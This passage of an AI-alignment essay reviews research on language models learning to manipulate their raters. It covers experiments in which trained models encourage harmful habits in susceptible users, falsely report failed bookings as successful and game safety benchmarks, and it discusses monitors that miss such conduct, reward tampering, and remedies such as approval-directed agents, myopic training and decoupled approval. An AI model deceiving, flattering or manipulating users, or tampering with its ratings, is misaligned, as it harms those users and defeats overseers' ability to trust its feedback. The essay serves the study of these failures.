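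The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already had safety training. The team used an iterated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single examples marked good or bad, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each round went as follows:

1. The current model talked with simulated users in a large number of new conversations.
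2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations became good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth became bad ones.
4. KTO made replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely, and the updated model began the next round.

There were four environments, with conversations of one or two turns.

| Environment | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
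|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Describes a harmful habit and wants approval for it | Encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or cast doubt on the wish to book |
| Action-advice | Hesitates over a harmful action | Play down the risks so that the user goes ahead |
| Political-questions | Reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

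When every user rewarded such behaviour, it appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The team then made most of the therapy-talk users sensible. Even with only 2% of them susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and to give the other 98% appropriate advice. Let $q$ be the susceptible share, $g$ the rating a harmful reply gains with a susceptible user, and $l$ the rating it loses with anyone else. A model that cannot tell users apart profits from harmful replies only if

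$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l$$

With $q$ at 2%, a model that cannot tell users apart would need a gain more than 49 times the loss, while a model that can tell them apart needs only a gain above zero. Making the typical user a better judge would not have helped, because the typical user already rated well.

In the first setup, the model could read in a user's profile that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Harmful behaviour emerged even faster when the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. In another variant, the two groups opened their conversations identically, and the model had to work out from the exchange which kind of user it was dealing with. It behaved harmfully with 75% of susceptible users and, by mistake, with 20% of the others.

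One of two remedies that Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, but it improved the model's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the safety data, those tests had not distinguished the trained model from the original when 2% of users were susceptible.

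The other remedy was in effect a more competent rater, GPT-4o-mini, which read the training conversations and removed those it considered harmful. Four versions of this filter often reduced the harm, though none worked best in every environment. In the booking environment, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking. The filter had trouble recognizing this as a problem, even though its instructions explained that users could not see the failed tool calls. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the overtly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

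It is unclear how far these results apply to real users, because the simulated users were crude, the booking tool failed every time, and in action-advice the harmful choice always turned out pleasantly. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters even if only a small minority of users rate in roughly this way. That is plausible, but the experiments do not show how large such a minority is or how strongly it would respond.

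It is also unclear how much of this is influence in the strict sense, because a user who already wanted approval and rewards it has not changed. Williams and colleagues prefer the term "feedback gaming" to "tampering" because the model mostly exploited faults in how users already rated. Only in the action-advice setting did the model's messages lead to experiences that raised the user's later ratings. The study is strong evidence that models learn through training to find users' susceptibilities, but it offers little evidence about lasting changes to raters.

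### Help that brings the system closer

A user who wants to judge holiday plans better might ask the assistant follow-up questions, tell it about past trips and let it see a calendar. All of this improves the user's judgement, but it also gives the assistant more information it could use to manipulate the user.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally knows nothing about the paid annotator rating its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators have in common. Users, by contrast, reveal information about themselves in conversation. In one version of the therapy-talk experiment, the researchers removed the profiles and made susceptible users hard to recognize. The model struggled to identify these users from a single message but could do so after a second turn.

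Leaving a judge's earlier decision in the conversation can also change how it responds to an opposing argument. Suttle and Lillis repeated their one-sided test this way, so that the argument came as a reply to the decision. GPT-5.1 became somewhat firmer, changing 6–11% of its decisions instead of 17–19%. But the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed rose from 11% to 55% with a large reasoning budget, and from 18% to 66% with a small one. The legal argument was the same in both versions, which suggests that the increase came from a tendency to agree with the user.

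However, more contact does not always mean more influence. When Dutta and Moharir challenged their judges three times in a row, 10% of verdicts differed from the original after the first challenge, 39% after the second and only 19% after the third, because some judges had returned to their original verdicts.

Tools raise a similar difficulty because many of them are models or depend on a model's output. The debate experiments showed that a critic can mislead the judge it is meant to help. Access to a model's written reasoning may not help much either. In a therapy-talk model trained with users of whom 10% were susceptible, the written reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user, which could easily reassure a rater who read it.

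Detectors can also fail. One detector that reads a model's internal activations scored 99.3% (guessing would score 50%) at recognizing bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues applied a similar detector to misleading outputs that had emerged from ordinary RLHF, it did little better than guessing.

Some kinds of help do not give the system more access to the rater. A user can check a train connection against a railway timetable, which the assistant cannot edit. The quotation-checking software in the debates run by Khan and colleagues was useful for the same reason. Users also learn from long contact with an assistant, for example by seeing which of its suggestions turned out badly. The effect of exposure therefore depends on how much the rater learns from sources the system cannot alter and how much access the system gains. None of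 the experiments covered here followed the same people for months to find out which effect is larger.

### Ratings that are right by changed preferences

Alice, who once asked for help to eat better, now enjoys fast food without worrying about it and gives her assistant top marks. If the value of a meal to her is whatever she now wants, value has moved along with her state, and

$$R_\theta(a) = V_\theta(a)$$

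Alice's error is zero, and a critic could check every statement in the conversation and find nothing to correct. The influence term is as large as ever, but it can be detected only by comparing her rating with the one she would have given earlier.

Someone who trusts competence to prevent manipulation can answer that most preferences depend on beliefs. Alice may have stopped worrying about her diet because she now thinks it is harmless, and a good critic could tell her that it isn't. If she then lost her taste for it, her changed preference would have rested on a mistaken belief. People can also learn to notice when their tastes are drifting. If Alice had written down in January what she wanted from the assistant, she could compare that with what she wants in June. But she would need more than skill at evaluating meals to decide which preferences to follow.

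Experiments have barely tested this argument. The simulated users in the study by Williams and colleagues retained nothing between conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the part on health, participants chose between two invented food supplements, either of which was a reasonable choice. For example, one sleep aid worked fast but could leave the user groggy in the morning, while the other was slower and gentler.

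Participants then either talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to promote one of the two products, or read cards that favoured one. More of those who had initially preferred the other product switched after talking with the model than after reading the cards, but only when the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. This shows that stated preferences can change even when no answer is correct. But participants may have switched because their beliefs about how well the products work changed, and the researchers measured the switch immediately after the conversation. Whether an assistant can permanently change someone's tastes remains open.

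### Where better judgement protects people

Most of the manipulation in these experiments worked through false beliefs, which a better-informed rater catches. A user who could see the booking record would not reward the claim that a failed booking had gone through. If enough users could see it, the claim would stop earning reward and training would stop producing it, so better information protects users during training as well as afterwards.

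People also have defences that do not depend on knowing the subject. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies in which a chatbot argued with participants about politics, usually against their initial view. Some participants first read a short, general warning that AI can persuade, which made them harder to persuade. Such a warning is practical and easy to give, but it may also lead users to discount everything an assistant says, including the honest explanation of why the modest Plan A is the best trip.

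Attempts to manipulate people do not always succeed. Akbulut and colleagues counted how often the model's replies in their public policy studies contained appeals that bypass a person's reasoning. At least one such appeal appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was only given a goal to promote. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing what people believed and did about policy, and both were more effective than the static cards on most measures. Some appeals were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because participants noticed and resisted them.

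If the frequency of manipulative appeals does not consistently predict their success, someone monitoring a system cannot assume that a low count means ratings are free of influence. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States in almost every comparison. Resistance in one domain or country may therefore be a poor guide to resistance in another.

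Having money at stake did not prevent the effect in the investment study or in the study by Wen and colleagues. In the first, participants could put their own bonus money behind their final decision, and more of them did so after talking with the model than after reading the cards. In the second, evaluators earned twice as much for a correct answer about a passage as for a wrong one, and RLHF still made them worse. The money may have made the effect smaller, but neither study had a comparison group without the incentive.

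Debate offers another kind of protection. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with advice from a single adviser, with two language models judging claims about Covid and climate. A single adviser raised the judges' accuracy when it was right and lowered it sharply when it was confidently wrong. GPT-4o depended more on the quality of its adviser, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B was swayed equally by strong and weak ones. Debate produced smaller gains but steadier results, especially for the weaker judge.

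An opponent protects the user only against manipulation within the exchange. It can point out that the remarks about how hard it is to find anything this year are irrelevant, and the user may then score Plan B at 4. It can do much less if an assistant has spent a year simplifying the user's tastes. The opponent might describe that change accurately, and the user might fully agree but still prefer the simple trip.

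### Which routes competence can narrow

Competence should protect raters most against manipulation of their beliefs, provided that they can check claims against records the system cannot alter and that they stay accurate while the system argues with them. Developers can test both conditions before deployment. They could measure a rater's accuracy before and after a long, one-sided conversation, and report the worst result among many attempts alongside the average. Training will probably still find some forms of manipulation that the tests missed, but these matter only where they raise ratings by more than the lead that honest work has earned.

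The role of mood is less clear. A careful rater may discount a cheerful tone, but none of these experiments separates the effect of mood from the effect of what the model said.

Being good at judging does almost nothing to stop an assistant from tampering with ratings after they are given. If the assistant can edit its rating log, it can overwrite a user's score for a plan, however well judged that score was. Securing the log takes different skills from judging plans and is usually someone else's job. Monitoring for edits helps only while the monitor can see everything the assistant is able to do.

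When a system manipulates a rater by changing their preferences, a more competent rater can undo the part of the change that rests on a mistake. The rest remains, because the rating is correct by the rater's current standard. To address that remaining part, a designer has to stop rewarding the system for causing the change or let someone other than that rater set the standard.

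## Approval-directed agents and short optimization horizons

Two related ideas would stop rewarding a system for making its evaluator easier to please. An approval-directed agent takes whichever action its evaluator would rate most highly on reflection, regardless of how that action affects later ratings. Myopic optimization trains a system by crediting each action only with its own immediate rating. Neither requires the designer to anticipate particular kinds of manipulation because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, managing a system's incentives can discourage a whole class of strategies, including unforeseen ones.

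### Choosing what the overseer would approve of

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the first idea in *Approval directed agents*. His example has a person, Hugh, overseeing an agent, Arthur, which chooses each action in three steps:

1. Arthur considers every available action.
2. For each one, it estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.
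3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

If $A(a)$ is the rating Hugh would give action $a$ on reflection, Arthur takes

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[A(a)]$$

where the expectation covers Arthur's uncertainty about Hugh's answer. Hugh seldom rates anything in reality, so he can oversee many such agents at once.

The holiday assistant's actions are the messages it could send. Suppose someone asked the user beforehand how good it would be to send Plan B with its flattery and discouraging remarks, and gave them hours to think. The user would probably recognize a sales technique and rate the message low. They would only have read a description of the flattery, so it would not have lowered their standards. A description can mislead too, and an agent that searched through enough long, elaborate plans might find one whose description fools Hugh. Searching over small single actions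 makes that less likely.

Later ratings play no part in Arthur's choice. Suppose that nudging Hugh towards simpler tastes lowers today's rating by one point and raises every later rating by half a point. An agent that maximizes its total rating over a month would nudge him. Arthur would consider only the lost point, and if Hugh could foresee the change in his tastes and disliked it, he would rate the nudge even lower. Good advice may still change Hugh's tastes as a side effect, and he will then rate later advice by his new tastes, but Arthur will not have chosen the advice in order to change them.

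The protection is weaker if Arthur has to learn what Hugh approves of from examples. Hugh occasionally enters a rating, perhaps after the action, and Arthur predicts what he would enter. Christiano wrote that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate these ratings, but added that the predictions depend on what Arthur does now. If an action would charm Hugh into giving a higher rating, an accurate prediction would be higher too. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high.

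### What the overseer has to know

Arthur acts only on what looks good to both it and Hugh, so the less capable of them limits the quality of its decisions. In chess it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. The proposal compensates by strengthening the hypothetical Hugh, who can have powerful computers, assistants (including Arthur) and far more time than any real decision allows. He can also judge smaller steps, such as which lines of play Arthur should explore.

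Hugh, the overseer, can judge the actions of Arthur, the agent, without knowing everything about the world. If Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence. This is much easier than judging whether a whole future is desirable, which a designer has to do when giving an agent a goal. But it assumes that Hugh can access everything Arthur knows that bears on the action.

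Problems can also arise when Hugh knows more than Arthur. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and going round has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. To prevent this, Hugh could approve of crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or he could penalize needless caution only slightly. If he rated an unnecessary detour 0.995, going round would have an expected rating of about 0.995, and Arthur would choose it.

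Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail gently. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would behave half-heartedly, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might conceal the problem to stop anyone from fixing it. This is plausible when ratings are careless, but less so when they are wrong in a particular direction. An agent that maximizes approval could seek actions that Hugh mistakenly likes, and Hugh would still rate Plan C highest if hours of reflection did not reveal the short connection.

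Christiano proposed making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur would not search for Hugh's mistakes. He thought the most important question for further research was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent this way without giving it internal goals.

### Training with a horizon of one step

Arthur's rule describes how an agent chooses, whereas myopic optimization describes how designers train one. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at time $t$ with

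$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate rating and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later ratings count. The nudge towards simpler tastes changes this sum by

$$-1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots\right) = -1 + \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

which is positive once $\gamma$ exceeds two thirds. Myopic optimization sets $\gamma$ to zero. Only the loss of one point remains, and training discourages the nudge.

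Setting $\gamma$ to zero does not stop the system from influencing the present rating. Let $\theta$ be the evaluator's state before the action and $\theta'$ the state when the rating is given. Myopic training on real ratings favours the action with the highest $R_{\theta'}(a)$, while the hypothetical Hugh would give the rating $R_\theta(a)$. The difference, $R_{\theta'}(a) - R_\theta(a)$, is what the system gains by influencing the evaluator before the rating is given. Plan B's three points of flattery are a gain of this kind, and shortening the horizon does not remove them.

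Carroll and colleagues note that RLHF for language models can be viewed as a myopic objective, since it scores single replies. They interpret sycophancy in chatbots as influence within that one step, in which the model in effect infers something about the user's state of mind and tailors its reply to win approval. Decoupled approval targets this incentive, which remains even when the objective is myopic.

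Myopic training can still produce a system that thinks about the future. If the ratings reflect an action's distant consequences, the system can score well by reasoning about them.

### When approval looks far ahead

For most useful work, the ratings have to reflect later consequences. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes an attempt to train agents to manage a store's stock over 90 days. The researchers began by training them on single morning decisions about reordering onions, each scored separately. The scores rose, but the business's value over the full 90 days fell, and the gains did not carry over to other stores. The scoring rule ignored that onions shared a truck, a supplier's minimum order and the store's cash with other products, and that stock bought one morning could spoil several days later.

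The obvious way to get foresight from an agent trained one step at a time is to have the evaluator judge each action by its expected long-term consequences. This combination is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Critics of myopic training object that the evaluator's foresight brings back the incentives that the short horizon was meant to remove.

Their first argument is mathematical. Let $M(s,a)$ be the evaluator's rating of action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the long-run value $Q$ of an action, assuming the best choices afterwards, satisfies

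$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Putting $M$ in place of $Q$ and solving for the reward gives

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

An agent trained with a long horizon on this reward would prefer the same actions as a myopic agent trained on $M$, so every one-step rating has an equivalent long-run reward. Conversely, if the evaluator rates each action by its true long-run value, the myopic agent learns what ordinary training would have taught it.

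Bob's case shows how far-sighted approval could go wrong. His own ratings of conspiracy material add up to +100 over three steps because the first exposure converts him. If an evaluator rated that exposure by accurately forecasting this total, a myopic system would learn to expose him. Bob would refuse, however, if someone described the plan to him today and asked for his approval. Both ratings look three steps ahead, but the forecast counts the scores he would give after converting, while his refusal applies his current standards. Far-sighted approval is dangerous in this example only if it uses the changed standards.

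Defenders of myopia also reply that the equivalence shows very little, because every policy, even a random one, is optimal for some reward function. They think it matters more which ratings and rewards people would actually give. A small mistake in a reward can make it worthwhile for an agent to gather power and resources, since these help with almost any goal. A small mistake in approval is less likely to do so, because an overseer who sees the agent accumulating power can disapprove of that step. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to go round in circles collecting points, and a person rating each turn of the wheel would have objected. Critics correctly answer that a person could also have given those turns a low reward. Any advantage of approval therefore lies in what people find easier to judge.

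The equivalence also assumes that the system cannot affect how its ratings are produced. If it can, an ordinary agent gains by steering towards situations where it can inflate its reward. A myopic agent may learn to tamper when it has an immediate opportunity, but it is not rewarded for creating one. The critics concede this but consider it unimportant, because even basic precautions should keep an agent from stumbling on a way to rewrite its training software, and an agent that did rewrite it would probably have planned to.

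This is reasonable for well-guarded code. The apple-collecting agent that Uesato and colleagues studied came across the blocks that stored its reward by chance, but those blocks were in the room with it. People are harder to guard than software, and an assistant has to talk to its user to do its job.

The critics make a separate argument about manipulation of people. In their example, a system writes a novel one paragraph at a time and receives a rating for each. It plans a good novel that also contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and if the prediction is detailed enough, it will contain the propaganda. Reading it sways the supervisor, who then rates the first paragraph a little higher. Training therefore reinforces the plan, even though each paragraph is rated as soon as it is written.

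A vaguer forecast might leave the propaganda out and still show that the book is good. The critics doubt this would work for demanding tasks. Someone supervising the design of a rocket has to foresee which bolts it will need months later, and the critics expect a forecast precise enough for that to be precise enough to persuade. This seems too pessimistic, since an engineer can check that a bolt fits without reading anything persuasive about it, and a supervisor can recognize propaganda without being persuaded by it. But the objection does identify a real problem, because a supervisor who leaves information out of the forecast to avoid being persuaded can't use that information to judge the work.

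The argument does not apply to systems that learn by imitation, as in iterated amplification, because nobody rates the model's own answer by its consequences.

### Two meanings of "myopic"

Some of this disagreement arises because "myopic" is used in two senses. It can mean that the rating ignores the action's actual consequences, or that the agent does no *credit assignment* of its own, meaning that it does not work out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. Suppose an assistant sends an email on its user's behalf. In ordinary training, the user can wait for the reply and reward the assistant then, and the algorithm passes the credit back to the email. If training is myopic only in the second sense, the user can still wait for the reply but must then score the email directly. If it is also myopic in the first sense, the user must score the email before anyone has replied.

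| How training treats an action | Who connects it with its results | Can later manipulation raise its score? |
|---|---|---|
| Credits it with later rewards | The training algorithm | Yes |
| Uses one rating, given after the results | The evaluator, in hindsight | Yes, if the manipulation has worked by then |
| Uses one rating, given before the results | The evaluator, by forecasting | Only if the forecast itself persuades |

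Defenders of myopic training had suggested keeping it competitive by having evaluators rate each action after seeing what happened, since they will then make fewer errors. But if ten actions together convince the evaluator that the outcome is wonderful, the evaluator will look back and approve of each one. Ordinary training would have reinforced the same ten actions by rewarding the last. Protection against multi-step plans therefore comes from rating each action before its results are known, and it lasts only as long as the evaluator's forecasts are good enough to train a useful system.

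How good the supervisor's judgments have to be depends on the task. Training a program to play the board game Go requires only a rule for recognizing who won, whereas rating every move in advance would require a supervisor who already understood the game better than the program. Debate and amplification might supply such a supervisor, in which case scalable oversight would support myopic training as well as reduce error. Critics expect even a debate about what to do next to go much better if the judge can see the outcome.

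*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for using outcomes. A system can game an approval evaluator by producing whatever the rater likes, but an outcome has no rater to please, so the only gap left is between the outcome and its measurement. This argument is persuasive when the measurement is independent of the user, as with a program that either runs or crashes. It is much less persuasive when the outcome is the user's satisfaction, because the user then supplies the measurement and the system may have changed the user.

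*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built for long tasks, finds that training increasingly relies on models that score intermediate steps. Scoring these steps does not by itself make the training myopic in either sense. The algorithm may still credit earlier steps for a later step's score, and each score may depend on what happened after the step.

### Clickbait and the cost of a short horizon

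Shortening the optimization horizon would not always reduce influence, even if designers could set the horizon exactly. Carroll and colleagues reconcile conflicting advice on horizon length by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing a user's mind takes ten steps, a system trained to optimize over five steps cannot learn to do it.

A longer horizon can also make influence more worthwhile, because changing someone usually reduces reward at first and there is more time to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for simple settings where the user can change only once and permanently. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing the change is the best policy for every sufficiently long horizon, because the initial loss becomes negligible when averaged over enough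 steps.

The third effect favors longer horizons, because they can reveal the later losses that influence causes. In their clickbait example, a misleading headline attracts more engagement today but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader who trusts the feed gives an honest headline 5 units of engagement and clickbait 8, while a disillusioned reader gives any headline 1. A system that looks one day ahead chooses clickbait. Over two days, clickbait followed by any headline earns 9, while two honest headlines earn 10. The shortest possible horizon gives the worst result here, so shortening the horizon can't help.

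YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the approach succeeded. They also warn that a horizon long enough to avoid clickbait may let a system learn another kind of influence, making users addicted, which takes many steps to learn. Carroll and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which influence is the best policy for every odd horizon and for no even one. Realistic cases should be less erratic, but a designer still has to know which kinds of influence are likely in a given product before choosing a horizon.

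In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) criticize the short horizon of current training. They argue that ratings of single conversations reward replies that are pleasant or save effort, and miss slow harms such as fading skills and emotional dependence. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who at first became more productive with AI but gradually lost some of their expertise. They do not claim that training methods are the only cause of such harms.

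A longer horizon would help with these harms only if the later signal reflects them. A specialist who has lost expertise may rate the assistant more highly than ever, so training a system on a year of such ratings would reward the dependence. A test of what the specialist can do unaided would be a safer signal, at least if the assistant cannot affect the marking.

### When training is less myopic than it looks

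Setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. For clarity, cooperating is called "invest" here and defecting is called "take".

| Previous move | Reward for investing now | Reward for taking now |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 0 | 1/2 |
| Take | −1 | −1/2 |

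In every case, taking earns half a point more than investing at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always invests averages 0 points per step, compared with −1/2 for one that always takes. A properly myopic agent should still take, because it should consider only the current step's reward. Investing represents any action that gives up some reward now to make later reward easier to earn, such as simplifying a user's tastes.

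Plain learning with a discount factor of zero passed the test, as the agents almost never learned to invest. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that selects the best learners, as they had in their prediction test. Large populations often learned to invest, although each learner still trained only on its immediate reward. The outer loop compared learners after they had had time to benefit from their earlier investments.

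The outer loop favoured learners that invested even when it compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that invests now has probably also just invested, so its current reward tends to be higher and selection favours it. A similar correlation can defeat myopic training even without an outer loop. *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, invested about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with a discount of zero. Because the agent usually repeats its last move, most of the rewards it records for investing follow another investment, and most of those for taking follow another taking. Its estimates for the two moves can then end up equal.

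Retraining can lengthen the horizon too. In 2016 YouTube was choosing each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Every choice was myopic, but the prediction covered everything that happened afterwards. Carroll and colleagues describe the cycle:

1. A model predicts the long-term result of recommending each video.
2. The system recommends the video with the best prediction.
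3. The company records what users do and retrains the model on it.
4. The new predictions reflect the new recommendations, and the cycle repeats.

They show that with accurate enough predictions, this converges on the policy that ordinary long-horizon training would find. Real predictions are imperfect and users change for other reasons, so it is unclear how close an actual recommender gets to that policy. A developer who relies on myopia would still have to examine every process that selects between versions of a system, including live tests that keep the version that retains the most users.

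Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner invests, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so investing no longer improves the first learner's standing. This brought investment close to the level of plain learning in most set-ups, but ten learners compared after every step still invested up to 20% of the time.

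Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, where showing an article increased users' interest in similar ones and bored users gradually left. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than plain training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so a test on a less accurate one could have missed the problem.

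## Decoupled approval

Even under purely myopic training, Plan B still gets three points for flattery. One remedy is for the assistant to describe the message it intends to send and have the user rate that description before sending anything. Uesato and colleagues use this arrangement to explain their own method but call it impractical because a person would have to respond before every step.

Decoupled approval avoids the wait by having the evaluator rate one action while the system takes another. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, the evaluator rates the other (the *query action*), and training uses only that rating. The action taken may still flatter the user or interfere with the rating software, but any resulting inflated rating usually goes to a different action.

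### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, had earlier separated an AI system's output from its feedback in a similar way. An *oracle*, in their sense, is a system that can do nothing but answer questions. It can still affect the world, because people act on what they read. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could give answers that make themselves come true, and a very capable one might talk its users into giving it more control. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* removes the reward for doing so:

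1. The oracle gives an answer $o$ to a question about some future quantity $F$, such as a company's profit.
2. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure event* $E$ hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.

The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

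where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is highest on average when the forecast equals the expected value of $F$. One example is $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle's best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value to expect if nobody reads the forecast. Swaying readers earns nothing, because the oracle is paid only when it has no readers. In machine-learning terms this is supervised learning on randomly selected episodes, as *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out.

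Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. A public forecast of 10.5 for that company would have been exactly right, so training a network on published forecasts would have rewarded exaggeration. The counterfactual oracle learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed wrong because they predicted the profits the companies would have made if the forecasts had not been published.

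The design also limits what people can ask. An automated system must be able to score the answer without itself being open to manipulation. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. Users also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on what people did with the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

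A personal assistant is a harder case than an oracle because it acts continually and there is no later number to score most of its actions against. Decoupled approval therefore keeps a person as the source of feedback and lets every action go ahead. It shares with the oracle the rule that feedback on an output should not depend on that output's effects.

### Two draws from one policy

The method assumes that the evaluator gives approval, a rating that already includes the action's later consequences, so training can be fully myopic. Let $A(k)$ be the approval that query action $k$ would receive if nothing the system did at this step had influenced the evaluator or the channel. Let $\pi_\phi$ be the policy, with $\phi$ standing for the adjustable numbers inside it. In the *policy-gradient* version, which adjusts those numbers directly, each step goes as follows:

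1. The system draws an action $a$ from $\pi_\phi$ and, independently, a query $k$ from the same $\pi_\phi$.
2. It carries out $a$.
3. It receives a rating $\tilde r$ of $k$, from the evaluator and channel in whatever condition $a$ has left them.
4. It updates the policy by

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha\, \tilde r\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k)$$

Moving $\phi$ along the gradient $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k)$ makes $k$ more probable, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. A high rating moves the policy further in that direction than a low one. The action $a$ influences the update only through its effect on $\tilde r$.

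Ordinary training on approval, or *coupled* approval, uses the same formula with $k = a$, so the evaluator always rates the action just taken. Decoupling requires little more than a second random draw, which makes it easy to add to standard reinforcement learning software.

The two draws will sometimes produce the same action, and a flattering message then receives the rating it inflated. But whenever the draws differ, the same inflation applies to other queries.

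### Why a uniform shift cancels out

Uesato and colleagues prove that the method works under one strong assumption, which they call additive query-independent corruption. Whatever the action does to the ratings, it must add the same amount to all of them:

$$\tilde r = A(k) + c_a$$

The shift $c_a$ can depend on the action taken but not on the action being rated. A button that adds ten points to the next score entered would satisfy this condition, as would a good mood that makes a user rate everything one point higher.

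Leaving out the constant $\alpha$, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A(k) + c_a)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(k)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_a\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k)\big]$$

The term on the far right contains all the tampering. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent draws, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

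$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_a\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}[c_a]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k)\big]$$

The last factor is always zero, since

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k)\big] = \sum_k \pi_\phi(k)\,\frac{\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(k)}{\pi_\phi(k)} = \nabla_\phi \sum_k \pi_\phi(k) = \nabla_\phi 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so making one action more probable makes others less probable. If a bonus doesn't depend on which action the evaluator is rating, its effects on the policy therefore cancel on average, leaving the update that untouched ratings would have produced. With coupled approval, the rated action $k$ is the action taken, $a$, so the bonus $c_a$ does depend on the rated action. Its effects no longer cancel, and the average update favours actions with a large $c_a$.

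The proof covers only the average update. Individual updates still contain the shift, so heavy tampering makes training noisier even if it does not bias the result. A correct average update also does not guarantee a good final policy. Uesato and colleagues show that expected approval never falls for a simple policy that mixes two fixed strategies, but they cannot prove that a neural network will converge on the best behaviour.

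It also matters that the tampering is additive. If tampering overwrites every rating with the same number, no algorithm can learn from the ratings. A rating scale with a maximum has a milder version of this problem. On a scale that stops at 5, a mood that adds three points turns both a 3 and a 4 into a 5, and the difference between them is lost for that step.

The proof holds even if the evaluator doesn't notice tampering or know that it is possible, which is a considerable advantage over schemes that depend on catching it. But decoupling only stops training from rewarding tampering. The system will avoid tampering only if the evaluator rates tampering actions below the alternatives.

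### Help or flatter

Suppose an assistant can only help the user, which deserves a rating of 1, or flatter the user, which deserves 0. But flattery adds 3 to ratings given at that step. The effect of decoupling depends on which ratings the 3 is added to.

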